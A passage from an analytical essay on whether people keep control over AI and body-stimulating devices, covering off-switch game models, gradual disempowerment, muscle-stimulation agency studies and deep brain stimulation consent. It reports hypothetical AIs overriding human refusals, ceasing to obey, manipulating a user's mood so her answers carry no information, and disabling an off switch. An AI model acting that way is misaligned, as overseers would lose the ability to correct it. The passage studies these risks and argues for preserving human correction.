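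This result weakens the hope that doubt would keep a superior machine obedient. If a person is right 70 percent of the time (e = 0.3) and a system is right 90 percent of the time, the system would serve her better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of implication, and say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to an unaccompanied toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. They add that this reasoning wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. However, it might apply to an adult who had let an AI make every decision for twenty years.

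However, the limit depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that its plan is worth +10, but it is worth −50 if the robot is wrong. Acting is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and asking is worth 9 − 14e, so asking is better when e is below about 0.36. The robot should therefore consult the person who is right only 70 percent of the time, because she would block most of the harmful plans. When some mistakes are much larger than others, accuracy is a poor guide to who should have the last word.

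People probably also take more care when more is at stake. Someone might often order the wrong sandwich but would hardly ever agree to an amputation by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into their model of an imperfect person, who makes most of her mistakes on unimportant matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes this assumption. This is sensible because a person whose mood an AI controls might be least reliable about the most important question, whether to keep the AI.

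Asking also takes time. In the example where the robot is 90 percent sure and the stakes are equal, even perfect advice adds only 1, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption does her more harm than that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how the burden of asking affects the best strategy. A sensible AI would choose her lunch without asking but would ask before selling her house.

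### When the machine shapes the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model extends easily to a robot linked to the person's brain, a case they don't consider. Suppose an AI controls the woman's mood and perception so thoroughly that she says yes to every plan. Asking her about the seaside is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting without asking. She still has a working off switch, but the AI learns nothing from her answer. If the AI shaped only a quarter of her answers in this way, asking would be worth 5. The protection can therefore weaken gradually, and she might not notice.

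An AI that aimed at what she wanted before the link would have a reason to leave her answers alone, because shaping them reduces the value of asking from 6 to 2. An AI that aimed at her satisfaction afterwards would have a reason to shape them, because every plan would be worth 10 if it could make her love whatever it did. The off-switch game assumes that her wishes stay the same, so it doesn't settle whether the AI should serve her earlier or later wishes. Neth (2025) leaves this complication out of the main analysis in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, but warns that a robot might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A working off switch wouldn't solve that problem. Evidence from patients can help to show how far real devices can alter a person's wishes.

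One precaution would be to ask someone the AI can't influence. If her brother guesses her real wishes correctly 70 percent of the time, asking him about the seaside is worth 3. That is half the value of asking her when her judgement was perfect and her own, but more than the 2 she now gets.

### A confident machine may not wait

Neth's main criticism applies even if the machine never tampers with anyone. In one example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely, so booking it is worth 40 on average. Asking an Alice who always answers correctly is worth 40.5, because there is a 90 percent chance that she would say yes, and the hotel would then be worth 45 on average. Asking loses this advantage if her answers are misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time,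 and they might be misleading because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

Rob could still listen to her, but if she said no, it could conclude that she had probably made a mistake and book the room anyway. Neth therefore argues that a machine can benefit from learning what people think without having any reason to defer to their decision.

Neth grants that booking is rational given what Rob believes, and if Rob has good grounds for its confidence, her refusal probably is a mistake. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to protect people when programmers couldn't describe human wishes correctly, and programmers would presumably find it just as hard to give Rob the right starting beliefs. Neth imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An AI that was wrongly confident people wouldn't mind could carry it out without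 asking.

Neth also argues that a machine might not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Perfect updating is computationally infeasible in many complicated cases, and a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome might avoid evidence that could mislead it. This argument is more speculative because, as Neth notes, nothing in current AI designs obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. The hotel example is more worrying because it needs only a confident machine and a person who occasionally says the wrong thing.

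### Obeying orders that look like mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers a person's values from her orders and then does whatever serves those values best. The ideal version of the second robot always obeys a person who always gives the best possible order. When her orders are sometimes worse than that, it serves her better than the obedient robot does, provided that its model of her is correct. In the paper's simulations, the second robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that it would have chosen anyway, which means that its user's orders would no longer have any effect even though nothing had gone wrong.

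The simulated person cared about ten features of each action, and the results were very different when a robot's model of her values left some of them out. Such robots obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary, but still did better than the blindly obedient robot.

The example of the man with the difficult father shows why a missing feature matters so much. He tells the robot to cancel his flight. If the robot's model includes happiness but not duty, it contains no good reason for the order, so the robot attributes the order to human error. Even if he repeated the order every day for a year, the robot would not learn about duty from it.

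Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this. The robot obeys its first ten orders even if it disagrees with them, then checks whether its own model would have led it to do the same. If the model would often have led it to act differently, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, robots that used this test did better when their models were missing features and no worse when they weren't. But the test needs orders that reflect the person's own judgement, so someone would have to run it before the AI began to influence her. It could also miss values she acquired later. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

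### An AI that knows what its user knows

It might seem that a fast brain link would solve the problem of missing features, because the AI could learn far more about the person. But if the AI already knows what she would say, it has less reason to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases in which the person and the machine each know something that the other doesn't. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

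| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should agree when she has the new version and refuse when she has the old one, since the code would then be worth −1 on average. This policy is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. She can then infer from the question that the code is new-version, and she refuses if it would crash her computer. The best policy therefore sometimes has the assistant acting without asking her, even though she reasons perfectly and it shares her goals exactly.

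Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant knows everything she knows, or she can tell it everything, there is a best arrangement in which it never asks her. This is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Musk does, that a fast link will keep people in charge, because an AI that could read everything relevant in her mind would not need to wait for her. Conversely, an AI that could tell her everything it knew could leave every decision to her, but she would have to take it all in. Between these extremes there is no simple rule, and in some of their examples, giving the person more information makes the assistant ask her less often.

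She loses nothing by the model's standard when the assistant stops asking, because it does whatever produces the most value for her. Garber and colleagues reply that the model's measure of value may leave out things a person cares about. She might want to make the decision herself, or the assistant might have slightly misjudged what she wants, and she has fewer chances to notice the mistake if it never asks.

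A machine's uncertainty about what people want therefore helps, but people can't rely on it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide what to do. They also describe an earlier attempt to design a robot that would accept shutdown. At best, this produced a robot that had no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off. For someone linked to an AI, a switch that works regardless of the AI's assessment of their judgement would be safer, preferably one that another person can press.

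### Societies that delegate

That other person might be a husband who notices that his wife now agrees to everything, or a judge who orders doctors to pause her implant. If everyone has delegated to AI, there may be nobody able to help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the main systems of society through a series of small advances in AI, without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability.

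*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version of this danger. As AI becomes more capable, firms use it more widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to live. Nobody intends this result and no single system causes it, so it isn't obvious what to switch off.

Competition could make the process hard to stop. Suppose a furniture company requires a manager to approve every order its AI places, and approval takes a day. If its rivals drop this rule and deliver a day sooner, the company will lose customers, even if every manager in the industry would prefer to keep the rule. Each company can switch off its own AI, but the first to do so may go out of business.

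A society might cope no better than a person after withdrawing from an AI system. A city that relied on AI to deliver all its food could legally vote to switch the system off, but its residents might go hungry within days.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that served humanity's interests perfectly. They would have to either submit to the AI or decide for themselves and get worse results. Krook expects institutions to favour the AI's decisions, so anyone who decided for themselves would meet resistance. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control of someone's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money and daily schedule, although she was well enough to tour the world.

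The comparison isn't very close, because many people doubt that Spears's conservatorship served her interests, whereas Krook's AI does serve people's interests. The conservatorship better illustrates why correction matters. In 2021, Spears told a judge, "I just want my life back." She still wanted to leave, and she could say so to someone outside the arrangement who had the power to end it. She might never have asked if her father had also controlled her mood, and asking might not have helped if the judge had been under the same guardian.

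Krook considers the objection that delegation is often a good thing. He cites a study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, so perhaps people should stop driving. Krook replies by imagining a car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because it is raining. But this car doesn't decide better than you do, because its model leaves out friendship, like the robot that had no concept of duty. Ordinary self-driving cars let the passenger choose the destination. Krook is right that it is unclear where to draw the line once machines outperform people in other fields as well, but people can draw a reasonable line without finding a uniquely correct one, as they do with speed limits.

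Krook also assumes that nothing can compensate for losing autonomy. He supports this by citing American slaveholders, who claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a good reason to distrust reports of happiness from whoever holds power, but it doesn't show that someone who asked for help and is pleased with it must be secretly miserable. Krook's assumption belongs to the view that running one's own life has value whatever the results, and people who worry only about safety don't need that assumption.

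*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios, observing that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a steady loss of human power. Neither is certain. A slow change gives people time to react, and voters who disliked the first results could require every company to get human approval for some decisions. The furniture company could then keep its managers without losing customers to its rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't claim that the outcome is inevitable either, but it says that preventing it would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation. Much therefore depends on people noticing the problem while they can still act, which they might not do if each step made life a little better.

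### When better judgement is a safety concern

An AI isn't dangerous merely because it makes better decisions than its user. If it chooses a woman's medicines better than she could, and she can stop it whenever she likes, its skill makes her safer. If she could also be certain that it would always understand what she wanted, she would lose no safety by giving up the ability to stop it. Mill might still object, but on grounds other than safety.

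The concern is that nobody has this certainty, and that an AI's good judgement makes people less prepared for its mistakes. In the seaside example, the robot's incentive to ask fell from 4 to 1 and then to 0.1 as it became more confident. The woman also has less reason to check an AI that is nearly always right, and may become worse at checking it. This does no harm while the AI is right, but when it is wrong, it may not ask her and she may not be able to tell.

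She can deal with much of this by keeping the final say where a mistake would be very large or permanent. Suppose an AI is 99 percent sure that a plan is worth +10, but the plan is worth −1,000 if the AI is wrong. Acting without asking her is worth −0.1 on average, slightly worse than doing nothing. Asking her first is worth 3.93 on average, even if she is wrong 30 percent of the time. Giving up the power to correct the AI is one of these decisions, because she couldn't undo it if it turned out to be a mistake.

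## Can people tell whether they or the machine moved their body?

An off switch helps only people who notice something they want to stop. A passenger can discover that an AI booked the wrong flight by reading her ticket, but if it moves her hand, she has to rely on what she sees and feels, and she might think she moved it herself. Researchers have used electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) to test whether people can tell. In EMS, current applied through the skin makes a muscle contract without the person willing it. This gives far less control than the earring has over its wearers, but it can move a healthy person's hand, and researchers can then ask that person who moved it.

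### How a current moves a limb

To bend a finger, the brain normally sends a signal down the spinal cord and along a nerve to a muscle in the forearm. EMS skips most of this route. A pair of electrodes on the skin over the muscle delivers short pulses of current that make it contract. One pair can curl the fingers, and another on the back of the forearm can straighten them. Researchers adjust the current for each person, because too little only makes the skin tingle and too much hurts.

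When people move by themselves, their nervous system generally starts with small, slow muscle fibres and adds large, fast ones if the task needs more force. This lets them pick up an egg without crushing it. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Myo Action* that an electric current activates both kinds at once, so the muscle contracts faster but less precisely than the person could contract it.

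Until recently, programmers had to write each movement in advance. A system called Affordance++ made people shake a can of spray paint before using it. The system would not have helped with a can of cooking oil, which looks similar but doesn't need shaking.

### From a spoken request to a contraction

In *Generative Muscle Stimulation*, Ho, Nith and colleagues (2025) used AI to work out the movements on the spot. The University of Chicago, where they built the system, says the paper won a best paper award at CHI 2026, a major human-computer interaction conference. The user wears glasses with a camera and microphone, and a suit that tracks her posture and can stimulate muscles in her arms, legs and torso through 80 channels.

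Suppose she is visiting Germany and can't work out how to tilt a window open. She says, "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation." The system then goes through six steps:

1. Software turns her speech into text and adds a picture from the glasses, her location, and what it has detected about her hands and the objects near them.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model writes a short description of how to open this kind of window.
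3. A second request to the model turns the description into body movements that suit her current posture.
4. A third request matches each movement to a library of contractions that EMS can produce.
5. A program with fixed rules checks the result against the limits of her joints. If a task needs a turn of 45 degrees and her wrist can manage only 14, the elbow supplies the other 31.
6. A voice tells her which parts of her body are about to move. Once she confirms, the current makes her fingers grip the handle, her wrist and shoulder turn it upwards, and her biceps pull.

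Working out the instructions took about 24 seconds on average. After each movement, the system takes a photograph and uses it to choose the next movement. If the cap is still on a pill bottle, for example, the system can repeat the twist up to five times.

The user can stop the stimulation by saying "EMS stop" or by moving against it, which the suit detects. The stimulation also stops if a joint hasn't moved for three seconds. She can choose a weaker setting that only nudges her, or one that makes her skin tingle to suggest a movement without causing it. But she can stop the system herself only because it doesn't control her speech and she can probably overpower it, since EMS is often too weak to open a pill bottle. Someone whose whole body was under an AI's control might be unable to speak or resist.

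Human Operator, a prototype from a 2026 hackathon, is much simpler. MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* describes it as a tool that lets AI "briefly take control of your body". The user says what they want to do, and a head-mounted camera films the scene. The software sends the request and the footage to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which picks a hand action. A small circuit board then switches the current to the right electrodes. The system can move the fingers and wrist, which is enough to wave or play a simple tune.

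Human Operator's *We gave AI a body* reports that the prototype won the Learn Track at the MIT Hard Mode hackathon. It advertises "Mastery without the years", but gives no evidence that users learned anything. Playing a tune because an electric current moves your fingers is different from knowing how to play it. The website also doesn't describe a way to interrupt a movement, though this matters less for a brief wave the user requested than it would for a machine that ran all day.

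### Noticing a wrong movement

Ho and colleagues tested whether people would notice if the machine moved them wrongly. They gave 12 people six tasks, such as opening the window and taking the stone out of an avocado. To give everyone the same experience, they generated the movements in advance, and an experimenter triggered them when the participant asked for help. They also turned off the voice that announces each movement.

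In five of the six tasks, the first set of movements contained a deliberate mistake. In one, the current shook a participant's left hand while they held the paint can in their right. In another, it turned their neck instead of the hand holding the avocado tool.

Participants still succeeded in 90 percent of the tasks that began with a mistake. They usually realised that something was wrong and told the system to try again. In most of the remaining cases, they worked out what to do without corrected movements. One participant felt the shaking in the wrong hand and copied it with the other.

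This is encouraging, but the conditions made mistakes easy to notice. Participants knew what they were trying to do and could see within seconds whether it had worked. Even so, some explained the mistakes away. When the current added pointless elbow movements to the camera task, one participant took them as a cue to look through the viewfinder, and another took them as a cue to put the camera down. Five people painted successfully without showing that they understood they should shake the can.

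Someone who had given an AI control of their career might find its mistakes much harder to spot. If it made them type a strange email, they might have to wait years to see whether the email was a blunder or part of a good plan. The participants who invented reasons for the elbow movements had only just started using the machine. People would probably be more willing to find reasons for the actions of a machine with an excellent record.

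### Who tapped the screen?

Participants in Ho and colleagues' study had little reason to doubt that the machine was moving them, since they had asked it to. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) studied a harder case, in which the person and the machine both try to make the same movement.

Twelve people held a hand over a touchscreen and tapped with their ring finger as fast as they could when a target appeared. An electric current from electrodes on the forearm could make the same finger tap. Each person did this 50 times, and the current came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds (ms) before the target and 400 ms after it. They rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Motors vibrated against the arm throughout so that the tingling wouldn't reveal when the current was on.

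Without any help, participants took 267 ms on average to tap. When the current came within 10 ms of the target, they tapped after only 47.5 ms, before they could have reacted. They could tell that they hadn't moved their finger themselves, and gave an average rating of 1.25. When the current came about 300 ms after the target, the average rating was 6.81, but by then most of them would have tapped anyway, and the machine didn't make them faster.

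The results in between are more interesting. When the machine made people up to 80 ms faster than usual, the average rating was 5.13. At a gain of about 160 ms, it was only 1.89. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the results. If g is the number of milliseconds gained, and we rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the curve is:

agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

This gives about 0.79 with no gain, 0.49 with a gain of 80 ms and 0.20 with a gain of 160 ms. Kasahara and colleagues chose 80 ms as the best compromise. Someone who would normally tap 280 ms after the target appears would then receive the current at 160 ms. The current takes another 40 ms to produce a tap, so the finger lands at 200 ms.

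A gain of 80 ms puts people about halfway down the curve, so the subtitle's claim of faster reactions "Without Compromising Agency" is too strong. The ratings also varied a lot. But participants gave the top rating, 7, to many taps that were faster than they could normally manage. One participant said afterwards that when they answered 7, they hadn't noticed the current moving them at all.

Kasahara and colleagues think this happens because people take around 200 ms to become aware that they intend to move. If the current arrives during that time, the movement can seem to come from the intention. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it measured only ratings and reaction times.

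### The same current with and without an intention

In a second study, Kasahara and colleagues compared four arrangements with 12 new participants, who did ten trials of each:

| What the person did | What the current did | Rating from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tapped | Only made the skin tingle | 6.4 on average |
| Relaxed | Moved the finger 160 ms after the target | 1.1 on average |
| Tried to tap | Moved the finger 160 ms after the target | Significantly below the first row and above the other two |
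| Tried to tap | Moved the finger when the target appeared | Not significantly different from the second row |

In the second and third rows, the current came at the same moment and there was no significant difference in how quickly the finger tapped, which suggests that the current was moving the finger in both cases. But people who were trying to tap felt much more responsible for the movement than people who were relaxing. They seem to have judged by whether the finger did what they wanted at roughly the right time, with little sense of what had moved it.

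Calling this feeling a simple illusion would be unfair, because the participants had decided to tap and would have done so a fraction of a second later. If a car brakes just before the driver's foot reaches the pedal, she can still fairly say that she decided to stop. But whether she has control depends on what the car does when she wants to keep going. Kasahara and colleagues couldn't answer the equivalent question about their participants, because they deliberately gave them no choice about whether to tap. They worried that people would justify a choice after the machine had made it for them.

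### When people decide not to move

Tanaka and colleagues gave 12 people that choice. The participants had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. In one version, the current came every time, just before the person would normally have tapped.

On red lights, participants could rarely resist. On average, they rated their feeling of control at 1.5 out of 7. One said the stimulation "took all sense of agency away". People can therefore clearly tell that something is wrong when a machine makes a movement they have decided against.

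The average rating was also low on green lights, at 3.5, even though the machine was then doing what participants wanted. It made them only about 26 ms faster than they had been in practice, well within the range where people in the 2019 study often accepted the movement as their own. The red lights may explain the difference, because once participants had found that their finger would tap regardless of what they decided, they had reason to doubt that they were causing the taps they wanted. But the two studies asked slightly different questions, so we shouldn't compare the ratings too closely.

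Three of the 12 participants said they had lost interest in the task. One let their hand go loose because the current was going to trigger anyway, and another stopped paying attention. This happened within 20 trials. It is a small result, but it suggests that people may stop trying to control their movements soon after they learn that trying makes no difference.

### Letting the person start the movement

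Tanaka and colleagues also built a device that stimulates a muscle only after the user has begun to contract it. The device detects the electrical activity that appears in the muscle shortly before it moves, then applies a current that finishes the contraction faster than the person could. An earlier study they cite found that movement followed electrical activity by 22.8 ms in voluntary contractions and 9.7 ms in involuntary ones.

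In a simple test without red lights, the device reduced the average reaction time from 198.6 ms to 175.3 ms. That gain of 23 ms is much smaller than 80, but people kept far more control:

| | Current every time | Current only after the muscle becomes active |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on green lights | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Average rating on red lights | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Correct responses | 50 percent | 89 percent |

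Half the lights were red, so a machine that pressed the button every time would score 50 percent. The newer device sometimes triggered when users hadn't meant to move, which kept their scores from being even higher.

Stimulating the brain is another way to leave the decision to the person. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) used magnetic pulses too weak to cause a movement to prepare the part of the brain that controls movement. People kept more of their sense of agency than with EMS, and that sense was accurate because they made the movement themselves. But the technique made them only 8 ms faster and needed a large magnetic coil on the head, and researchers had not shown that it preserved agency when people had to decide whether to move.

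### Is feeling in control good evidence of control?

These experiments show that a person can feel that they made a movement when a machine made it for them, but not that people will accept any movement as their own. People's sense of agency seems to be a good guide to whether they wanted a movement, but not to what caused a movement they wanted.

This could still leave someone badly mistaken about how much a machine was moving their body. Suppose an AI started 1,000 of a woman's movements every day, 990 of which she was about to make anyway. If the results carried over from tapping to ordinary life, she might notice only the other ten and conclude that the AI rarely moved her. As it learned to predict her better, she would notice even less. Nearly all of these movements would be ones she wanted, but the AI would start them without waiting for her decision.

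A company could also make its users feel more in control without giving them more control. Kasahara and colleagues discuss Wired Muscle, a device that makes a person's hand close on a falling pen. It originally closed the hand 60 ms after someone dropped the pen. They calculate that the device could wait until 200 ms and the hand would still catch the pen. The longer delay would raise the user's expected sense of agency, or feeling of having caught the pen themselves, from 0.18 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would give them no more say over whether their hand closed.

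This research supports only tentative conclusions. The agency experiments with EMS involved small movements of one or two fingers in short laboratory sessions. Each study had only 12 participants, and most were in their twenties. Pedro Lopes co-authored all of the EMS and brain-stimulation papers discussed here, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat the work.

The experiments also don't test the most worrying possibility, that a machine could make someone want to move before moving them. EMS acts on the muscles and can't do this, but the brain stimulation described earlier produced both urges and movements. If a device produced the urge and then the movement, the person might feel no conflict between the two. Devices that change mood raise a similar problem over a much longer period.

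### When the machine carries out the person's own decision

A machine can do all the work of moving someone's body and still leave them in control, as it did for the man with a spinal injury who fed himself with implants that passed commands from his brain to his arm muscles. Researchers at the Feinstein Institutes in New York have tested a "double neural bypass" in a paralysed man. It also sends signals from sensors on his hand to his brain so that he can feel what he touches.

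Control depends on whether a different decision would have led to a different movement, and in this respect these systems are almost the reverse of the tapping experiment. The people who tapped had healthy hands and often felt in control, but when Tanaka and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, participants could hardly ever stop their finger from moving. A paralysed man depends on the machine for every contraction, but his arm should stay still if he decides not to reach.

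This depends on the machine detecting the person's decision correctly. Tanaka and colleagues cite an attempt to trigger EMS from brain activity, in which the rates of false alarms and missed intentions reached about 30 percent. If a machine lifted a man's cup when he had only thought about drinking, he would presumably notice, as people did on the red lights. He might find it harder to notice the machine's role if he had still been undecided when it lifted the cup.

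### Four dimensions of control

In 2026, a group of specialists described four ways in which control can vary when computers move people's bodies. Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, developed them at a five-day workshop with 24 participants:

- **Agency:** how much control the user has, or thinks they have.
- **Directness:** whether the control is explicit or implicit.
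- **Initiation:** who starts a change in control.
- **Transparency:** whether the user can see that the control is happening.

The first of these combines control with the feeling of control. The tapping experiments separated the two, so it would be better to measure them separately. The other three help explain why the window system is less worrying than a hidden current that speeds up a tap. The woman at the window asks for help, hears what is about to happen and confirms it. In the tapping experiment, a timer triggered the current, and participants often couldn't tell that it had moved them.

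Mueller and colleagues recommend giving every such system a kill switch, and note that users also need to be able to find out that they can take back control. A switch would work well for the window, because the movements take several seconds, but it wouldn't stop an unwanted tap. A current can move a finger in about 40 ms, while people need roughly 250 ms to react, so the finger would move before they could reach the switch. For fast movements, the person has to be able to refuse in advance, or the machine has to wait for a signal from their own muscles.

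Handing control back can be difficult too. Mueller and colleagues discuss an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, that helps an injured person to walk. If it gradually reduces its help to keep the person from depending on it, it may serve their long-term interests while overriding what they want that day. Someone with limited movement might also need another person to take the frame off, even if they wanted to stop and knew where the switch was.

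Even a person who could easily stop using the machine might see no reason to if every movement felt like their own. Because that feeling is not a reliable guide to how much the machine is doing, they would need another way to check. They could record each time the current came on, or ask a friend to switch it off at random for an hour and see what their hands still did.

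## Does consent still count when a device changes mood or perception?

A friend can switch off a muscle stimulator and see what the user's hands still do, but it is harder to find out what someone would want if an implant stopped affecting her mood. If the implant makes her content, she may well ask to keep it, and her doctors have to decide how far to trust that request. Doctors have faced this problem with deep brain stimulation (DBS) patients, although the mood changes were often accidental and no AI chose them. Devices that act on the senses raise a related problem, because they can change which options look worth choosing.

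### How deep brain stimulation works

In standard DBS, a battery-powered stimulator under the skin of the chest continuously sends current to electrodes in the brain. Researchers don't know exactly why this helps. Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, describe the hypothesis that the current inhibits the neurons around the electrode, much as destroying them would, but only while the current is on. Some effects take a few hours to wear off. Scars from the electrodes remain, and long-term stimulation may cause small lasting changes.

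Most people with DBS have it for a movement disorder. In Parkinson's disease, it often targets the subthalamic nucleus, which is involved in emotion as well as movement, so a current meant to steady someone's hands can also alter their mood.

Patients have less say over deep brain stimulation (DBS) than over most treatments. Someone who dislikes a drug can stop taking it, but Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, point out that DBS patients largely depend on a doctor to change the settings. A patient who wants a different setting therefore has to convince a doctor that the change is worth making.

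### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues, describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received DBS for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. Leentjens and colleagues later explained that the range of tolerable settings had narrowed as his disease advanced. Eventually no setting could control his symptoms without impairing his judgement.

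He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. His doctors asked him to choose while he was not being stimulated, because they considered him competent to decide in that state. He chose the ward, and they arranged his legal commitment as he wished.

If they had asked him while he was manic, he would presumably have wanted to keep the stimulation too, but they would have learned much less from his answer, because he couldn't properly weigh what he was giving up. Turning the stimulation off didn't put him in a neutral position either, because he then had to choose while his paralysis-like symptoms were at their worst. He might have cared less about moving if he had been able to walk around while deciding. But he wasn't mistaken about what life in the nursing home would be like.

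His decision has something in common with Mill's slave contract, since he used his judgement to agree to a life without it. The important difference is that his choice didn't have to be final. His doctors could turn the stimulation down, though that would have been unpleasant, and ask him again.

### Asking to be happier

DBS can also produce pleasure directly. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient who smiled and felt euphoric when doctors stimulated the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012) discusses a patient who asked for more stimulation to feel happier. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* uses the 2012 paper to ask whether doctors or the patient should set the level.

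It would be odd to refuse merely because the patient wanted to feel good. Doctors often prescribe drugs for that purpose, and it is strange for one person to decide when another is happy enough. But a setting slightly above a pleasant one can cause mania, which left the Dutch patient in debt. The patient is also asking while under stimulation. Someone who has drunk two glasses of wine may want a third for a good reason or because of the first two, and a listener can't tell which from the request alone.

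Another patient, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), felt very happy with DBS although it hadn't reduced her symptoms. The treatment had failed in its original aim, but she could compare her life with and without it. Her doctors could also look at evidence other than her mood, such as whether she was sleeping, paying her bills and getting on with her family. A person whose AI chose her mood and also ran her life would lack this check, because the AI would pay her bills whether or not her happiness was good for her.

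### A device that chooses when to act

Closed-loop DBS measures brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation, so unlike standard DBS, it responds to how the patient feels. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) describe building such a treatment for a 36-year-old woman. She had been severely depressed since childhood, and neither several drug combinations nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped.

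They first placed ten electrodes in her brain for ten days. She rated her mood 335 times while they recorded her brain activity and tried stimulating different places. When her symptoms were bad, fast electrical activity increased in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Stimulating part of the ventral striatum and the tissue above it relieved her symptoms in 11 of 13 attempts.

The team then implanted a permanent device with one lead at each of the two sites. Whenever activity in the amygdala crossed a threshold, the device stimulated the other site for six seconds. It detected the pattern 468 times a day on average, but the team capped treatment at 300 bursts, or half an hour, a day so that it wouldn't disturb her sleep. She couldn't feel the bursts at the chosen strength.

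Her score on a standard depression scale was 33 before treatment and 14 after twelve days. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. She said, "My lens of the world changed," and credited the device with returning her to her "best self", according to BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*.

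She agreed to a policy rather than to each burst, and she couldn't have refused a particular burst because she didn't know when it was happening. That seems acceptable here because the policy was narrow. Her doctors chose the place, strength, trigger and daily limit, and the device determined only the timing.

### How well closed-loop treatment works

One patient's recovery is weak evidence that closed-loop treatment works. She didn't know the location or settings of the stimulation during testing, but her clinicians sometimes did, and there was no comparison group. Larger trials of standard DBS for depression give reasons for caution. Krystal, Chang and colleagues, in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, summarise two trials that compared real stimulation with sham stimulation, in which the device delivers no current:

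| Part of the brain | Patients | Improved with real stimulation | Improved with sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral capsule and striatum | 29 | 20% | 14% |
| Subcallosal cingulate | 90 | 20% | 17% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Results look better over longer periods. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites an analysis in which half of 275 patients improved in the long term, though no regulator had approved DBS for depression. Neuroscience News reports that 13 of 26 patients improved in an open-label trial, meaning they knew they were receiving stimulation. The current may have helped these patients, but so may hope, close medical attention or the passing of time.

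The San Francisco team that treated the 36-year-old woman designed a trial that could help separate these explanations. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) announced it as a five-year study of 12 patients. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a 2025 review, reports that the trial was still under way and that each patient was due to receive closed-loop, fixed and sham stimulation in random order, without knowing which was which. The team also plans to treat people with bipolar depression, according to UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*. A device that lifted their mood too far could bring on mania.

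These results make it unlikely that current technology could keep a person contented whatever happened to her. But they suggest that some people's mood responds to stimulation they can't feel, which is enough to raise the question about consent.

### Does stimulation change people's personality?

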